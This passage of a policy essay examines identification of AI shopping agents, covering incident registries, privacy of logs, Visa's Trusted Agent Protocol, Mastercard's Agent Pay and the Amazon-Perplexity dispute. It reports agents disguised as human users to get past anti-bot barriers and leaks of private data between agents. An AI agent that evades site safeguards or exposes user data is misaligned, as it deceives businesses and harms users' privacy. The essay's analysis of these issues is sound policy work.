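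Public catalogues depend on what people disclose. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events. In 336 of them a generative AI system acted as an agent, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. That share depends on which kinds of events the registry includes, so it doesn't measure how risky agents are. Collecting incidents doesn't reduce risk by itself, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out. Someone has to find the causes and fix them. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

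For purchases, a more direct remedy would be to give the buyer and the seller a right to see the relevant part of the log. Chan and colleagues warn that people harmed by agents may lack the power to act even if they have the information, but a buyer disputing a charge already has somewhere to take the evidence.

### Records of agents are also records of people

A shopping agent's log shows what its user bought, and perhaps everything the user considered and why. Chan and colleagues write that if agents take over enough of people's activities, information about the agents might amount to information about the people. Agents may be easier to watch than humans because their activity passes through deployers, and a government or a deployer could abuse that access. Purchase records alone can understate how much private information agents expose. Wang and colleagues describe research in which private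 information appeared in messages between agents even when it was absent from their final output.

One critic of the June 2024 paper would require full IDs only from business and government agents. A personal agent would carry a user ID and perhaps the model's version, and the authorities would need a court order to learn more. The critic fears that a central ID provider would have to inspect an agent's model, knowledge and task before declaring it safe, and so would learn about its user's illnesses, travel and relationships. Under an authoritarian government, nobody could prevent the misuse of those records.

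This misreads the paper. Deployers assign the IDs and don't have to judge an agent safe first. The worry about surveillance is still serious, because deployers hold users' instructions and account details, and a government can demand them. The two sides are closer on the remedy than they seem. The critic accepts user IDs and court orders for personal agents, and the June paper doesn't require an ID to contain the user's name. The January paper also suggests that visibility into business uses may matter more than visibility into personal ones. But exempting personal agents altogether would be a mistake, because the phone thief could use a personal account.

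Chan and colleagues would match the amount of data collected to the risk of what the agent does, and give each party only the information it needs for a legitimate purpose. A regulator studying market trends could use totals, which can include enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. Researchers could get individual logs without names. An investigator who needs a name might have to show a compelling reason or get approval from an outside adjudicator. However, removing names from a shopping log may not hide who the buyer is if the log still contains a delivery address.

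For cases where a regulator needs names, Chan and his coauthors point to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees US derivatives markets. It collects identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a set threshold, so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers. A similar rule for agents would exempt most people's shopping. But if the threshold were $10,000, a regulator would need some information about smaller totals to notice someone who splits $36,000 of purchases into $9,000 at each of four banks. Banks could report those totals under one pseudonym per customer, shared across banks, and reveal the name only if the combined total passed $10,000 and an adjudicator agreed.

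## Who could make agents carry IDs, and has it happened?

A shop benefits when agents carry IDs, but the people who run the agents may see only the drawbacks, since an ID takes work to set up and makes its user easier to track. Someone else therefore has to give them a reason to use one. In their June 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues consider who could do this and how.

### Where the pressure could come from

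Service providers can require IDs most directly, because an agent can't buy anything without them. In 2024 many AI systems reached services through plugins, which are programs that send requests to a service without clicking through its web pages. A provider could offer a plugin that accepts only agents with IDs, and agents would have a reason to use it, since plugins were more reliable than clicking. But anyone could write another plugin for the same service without the ID requirement. The provider might then have to restrict the service itself, for example by allowing visitors without IDs enough requests for a human shopper but too few for an agent running hundreds of searches.

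Providers could also reward agents for showing IDs. Many websites use CAPTCHAs, tests meant to keep software out. A site could let an agent skip the CAPTCHA if it presents an ID, and ask for an ID from any visitor who fails the test.

Governments could require banks to ask for an ID when an agent makes a large transaction, much as they already require identity checks for some transactions by people. The legal duty would fall on the bank, which a regulator can easily find, rather than on the agent's user.

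The third source of pressure is counterparties who prefer to deal with identified agents. Chan and colleagues compare this to the spread of HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. HTTPS gradually became normal without a central authority forcing websites to adopt it, as browsers warned people about sites without it and search engines and other organisations pushed for it. Future software could inspect agents' IDs and warn users in the same way.

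I̶n commerce the comparison is weaker than it looks.

A shop that turns away an unidentified agent loses a sale, while browser makers lost little by warning users about insecure sites. Browsers also had a simple test, which was whether a site's certificate was valid. Chan and colleagues concede that it is unclear what information in an ID would justify refusing to deal with an agent.

If enough parties preferred agents with IDs, a separate channel could emerge in which agents check one another's IDs and deal mainly with each other. Business there might be quicker and more reliable. Agents without IDs could be at a severe disadvantage, and their users might have to accept the privacy risks of IDs to take part. Chan and colleagues don't claim to know whether this would be good on balance.

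### What agents disclosed by the end of 2025

The best survey of actual practice is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Kolt, a coauthor of both 2024 papers, was one of its senior authors. The team selected 30 widely used, general-purpose agents from 95 candidates, using those available on 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks.

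For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, or 1,350 in total, from websites, documentation, published papers and demos. They ran no experiments on the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The main findings on identification were:

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
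| Published, stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges | 7 |
| Strings like those of the Chrome browser, sent from home or local connections | 6 |
| Digitally signed web requests | 1 |

The rows answer different questions, so they don't add up to 30. The first figure covers only what developers have documented, so some of those 21 agents may disclose more than that. Business platforms generally leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI. An agent that works inside the user's own browser may send that browser's usual string, so a browser-like string isn't always a deliberate disguise.

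Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. A website can check the signature against a published key to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature doesn't identify which instance of the agent sent it.

In a later study, *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tested how shops treat agents that identify themselves. They sent two automated programs, which gave their own name and their operator's, to 555 merchants' websites. At 105 sites (18.9%), neither program could read the home page. The share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The programs were unfamiliar research tools, so a well-known shopping agent might have done better, and some of the sites may block all automated visitors. Still, a developer has little reason to identify an agent to a site that will then refuse it. Shops need some way to tell which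 names to trust.

### How Visa's protocol works

Visa offers one in its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it released in October 2025. It developed the protocol with Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain the process from Cloudflare's side, and Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) gives an overview for merchants. A purchase goes roughly like this:

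1. The developer registers the agent with Visa, and the agent's public key goes into a directory that Visa hosts.
2. The agent visits a shop and signs its request with the matching private key. The signature covers the shop's web address and the specific page. It also includes a start time, an expiry time, a single-use code and a tag for either browsing or paying.
3. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, looks up the public key. It checks that the request hasn't expired, that nobody has used the code before and that the tag is valid, and then verifies the signature.
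4. If the customer has consented, the agent can pass on details such as an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a stored card.
5. The shop decides whether to let the agent browse or pay.

In Lohe and Allen's sample request, the signature is valid for an hour. If a thief copied the request and sent it again within that hour, the check on the single-use code should catch the copy. The thief also couldn't use the copy at another shop, because the signature covers the web address.

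The protocol overlaps only partly with the agent ID that Chan and colleagues proposed:

| What an investigator would ask | Agent ID (June 2024) | Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The system's identifier, signed by the deployer | A key registered with Visa |
| Who authorised it? | The deployer's private records lead to a user account | Customer and card details, shared with consent |
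| Which instance? | An identifier for each instance | A session identifier, used to prevent replays |
| Any past incidents? | A link to an incident database | None mentioned in the overview |
| Any sub-agents? | Links to ancestors and descendants | None mentioned in the overview |

Visa's protocol is more convenient for an ordinary sale, since the shop can recognise a returning customer without asking the deployer. It seems less useful for an investigation. In the invented case of Dana's $900 ticket, the airline could confirm that Birch's registered agent placed the order, and it might receive Dana's email address. But the overview describes nothing that would lead the airline to Alder's assistant, which started Birch's agent. The session identifier is meant to stop anyone reusing a request, so it may not help two shops tell that they dealt with the same instance.

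Visa says the signature lets a merchant verify that the agent has the user's permission to act. But the signature in step 2 is made with the agent's key rather than the user's, so the merchant is relying on the agent's developer to have obtained that permission, and on Visa to have approved a trustworthy developer.

### Proof of what the user wanted

Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, uses the same underlying method of signing requests, Web Bot Auth, and has its own directory of registered agents. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* covers permission in more depth, advising merchants with the most advanced checkouts to test whether their systems can register a user's intent and reject purchases outside it. Merchants in Agent Pay can also check a chain of three credentials, which Mastercard calls Verifiable Intent. The chain serves much the same purpose as the delegation tokens that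 South and colleagues proposed.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol takes a similar approach, with signed records of the user's intent and of the shopping cart. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in, is also working on proof of user consent. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that signed records don't prove that the cart matched the person's request, and that they exist only where a merchant has adopted the protocol.

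Public standards are at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, but it focuses on agents inside enterprises. Those agents are easier to identify in one respect, because a company can set the login rules for its own agents, while an airline has no such control over a stranger's agent.

### Amazon and Perplexity

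Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is over Comet, a browser with a shopping agent that Perplexity chose not to identify. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get around technical barriers. It also objected that the agent sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, as Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law Congress had aimed at digital "breaking and entering". It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Mondaq.

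In the March injunction, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation, barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon's claim under California's computer-fraud law was unlikely to succeed for the same reason as its federal claim.

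Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court declined, but its ruling concerned only the injunction, so the lawsuit is unresolved.

Both companies have a point. Amazon has good reason to want to know when software is placing orders, but it also has a commercial reason to keep out agents that ignore its advertisements. It could use the same identifying string for both purposes. Developers will be reluctant to identify their agents as long as they expect shops to use the information mainly to block those agents. This is a good argument for the milder approach Chan and colleagues recommended in 2024, in which services slow down agents without IDs but still let them in. This approach would work better if shops also committed to admitting agents with IDs.

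### Agents that pass as humans

A shop can demand an ID only from visitors it recognises as agents. In their January 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could avoid the interfaces built for software and use a website as a person does. Some developers advertise that their agents can do this. For example, Staufer and colleagues report that the maker of Browser Use markets the agent as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

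Websites could try to detect or trick such agents. Chan suggests that anti-bot companies could feed them irrelevant content or alter pages in ways that people wouldn't perceive. He doubts this will work for long, since developers are trying to make agents harder to mislead. Studies cited by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that browsing agents behave differently enough from people to be distinguishable, but that CAPTCHA-style tests don't reliably stop them.

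Another option is to require proof of human identity for high-risk actions, as banks do when they open accounts. Agents might get around this with forged or stolen documents. A more private version, called proof of personhood, would show that a visitor is a unique human without revealing who they are. But a person could pass the check and then let an agent take over.

These checks also affect people who don't use agents. If a shop can't tell agents from humans, it has to check every customer's identity. That may be acceptable for a large bank transfer, but it's hard to justify for a small grocery purchase.

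### Agents without a deployer

Self-run agents have no deployer to issue an ID or answer questions about it. Their users may be willing to identify them, but if shops start to require IDs, these users will need an easy way to get one or will have to switch to a deployer's agent.

In both 2024 papers, Chan and his coauthors suggest an issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues free HTTPS certificates to websites and did a lot to make HTTPS common. A similar service could work with the open-source software that people use to run agents, so that users could easily request an ID and attach it.

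A free ID for agents, modeled on Let's Encrypt, would help more with exclusion than with tracing. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. A similar ID for agents could confirm that two orders came from the holder of the same key, but an investigator would still need to find the holder. Someone with a bad record could also request a new ID. An issuer that checked applicants' identities would solve these problems, but it would be slower and more expensive, and it would hold records that worry privacy advocates.

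Companies that rent out computing power could do some of the checking instead. Running many agents takes a lot of hardware, which is usually cheaper to rent than to buy. A provider that noticed a large deployment could ask the customer for proof that its agents have IDs or other visibility measures. This might catch a company running thousands of unidentified agents. It would probably miss the phone thief with 40 sub-agents, and certainly someone running one agent on a home computer.

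The January paper acknowledges that this would create privacy risks. A handful of companies dominate the market for computing power, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. Those companies could infer sensitive information from what they saw, and attackers could steal it if security was poor.

Requiring IDs from approved deployers has a similar drawback. Users would be pressured to choose those deployers even if they kept invasive logs or didn't support the user's language. If only a few companies qualified, more of the economy would depend on them. If IDs contained information about users, a shop might also unfairly turn away a whole group of customers because they shared a trait that correlated with fraud.

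Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage. Governments could start with voluntary standards, require IDs only for high-risk services, or concentrate on businesses above a certain size. Courts could also consider IDs when deciding how much users owe for harm caused by an agent they run themselves. US health-privacy law already does something similar by letting regulators reduce fines for organisations that followed recognised security practices. The liability approach seems the most promising for small purchases, such as groceries, because it gives users a reason to adopt IDs while still letting agents without them buy things.

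### Who is likely to build the rest

In his later essay on the role of governments, Chan argues that private companies will build most of the infrastructure agents need. Customers want agents that shops will accept, so companies can profit from building ways to identify agents. He expects companies to have less incentive to address systemic risks, as with pooled monitoring.

Events since then mostly fit this forecast. OpenAI, Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard all built ways to recognise agents, and these mainly help sales go through. Visa's overview unsurprisingly leaves out incident histories and links between sub-agents, which would be more useful to investigators and future victims than to the people choosing which agent to use.

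Chan thinks governments are clearly needed for only one job, letting companies verify the official identity documents that agents present. Otherwise, he recommends that governments watch for problems with security, interoperability and neutrality (whether the infrastructure works equally well for all agents). He acknowledges that companies may not respond to incentives as rationally as he assumes, and that governments may lack the technical skill to do better.

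Interoperability looks fairly good so far. Visa and Mastercard keep separate directories, but both rely on Web Bot Auth, and American Express plans to use it too. Neutrality is a bigger concern. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let a shop automatically admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard, past the other bot defences that unregistered agents would still face. This would be a version of the separate channel that Chan and colleagues described in 2024, with payment networks deciding which agents get in.

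Chan suggests that consumer protection agencies test new agent infrastructure for this kind of favouritism. An agency could place the same orders through registered and unregistered agents and compare how many go through.
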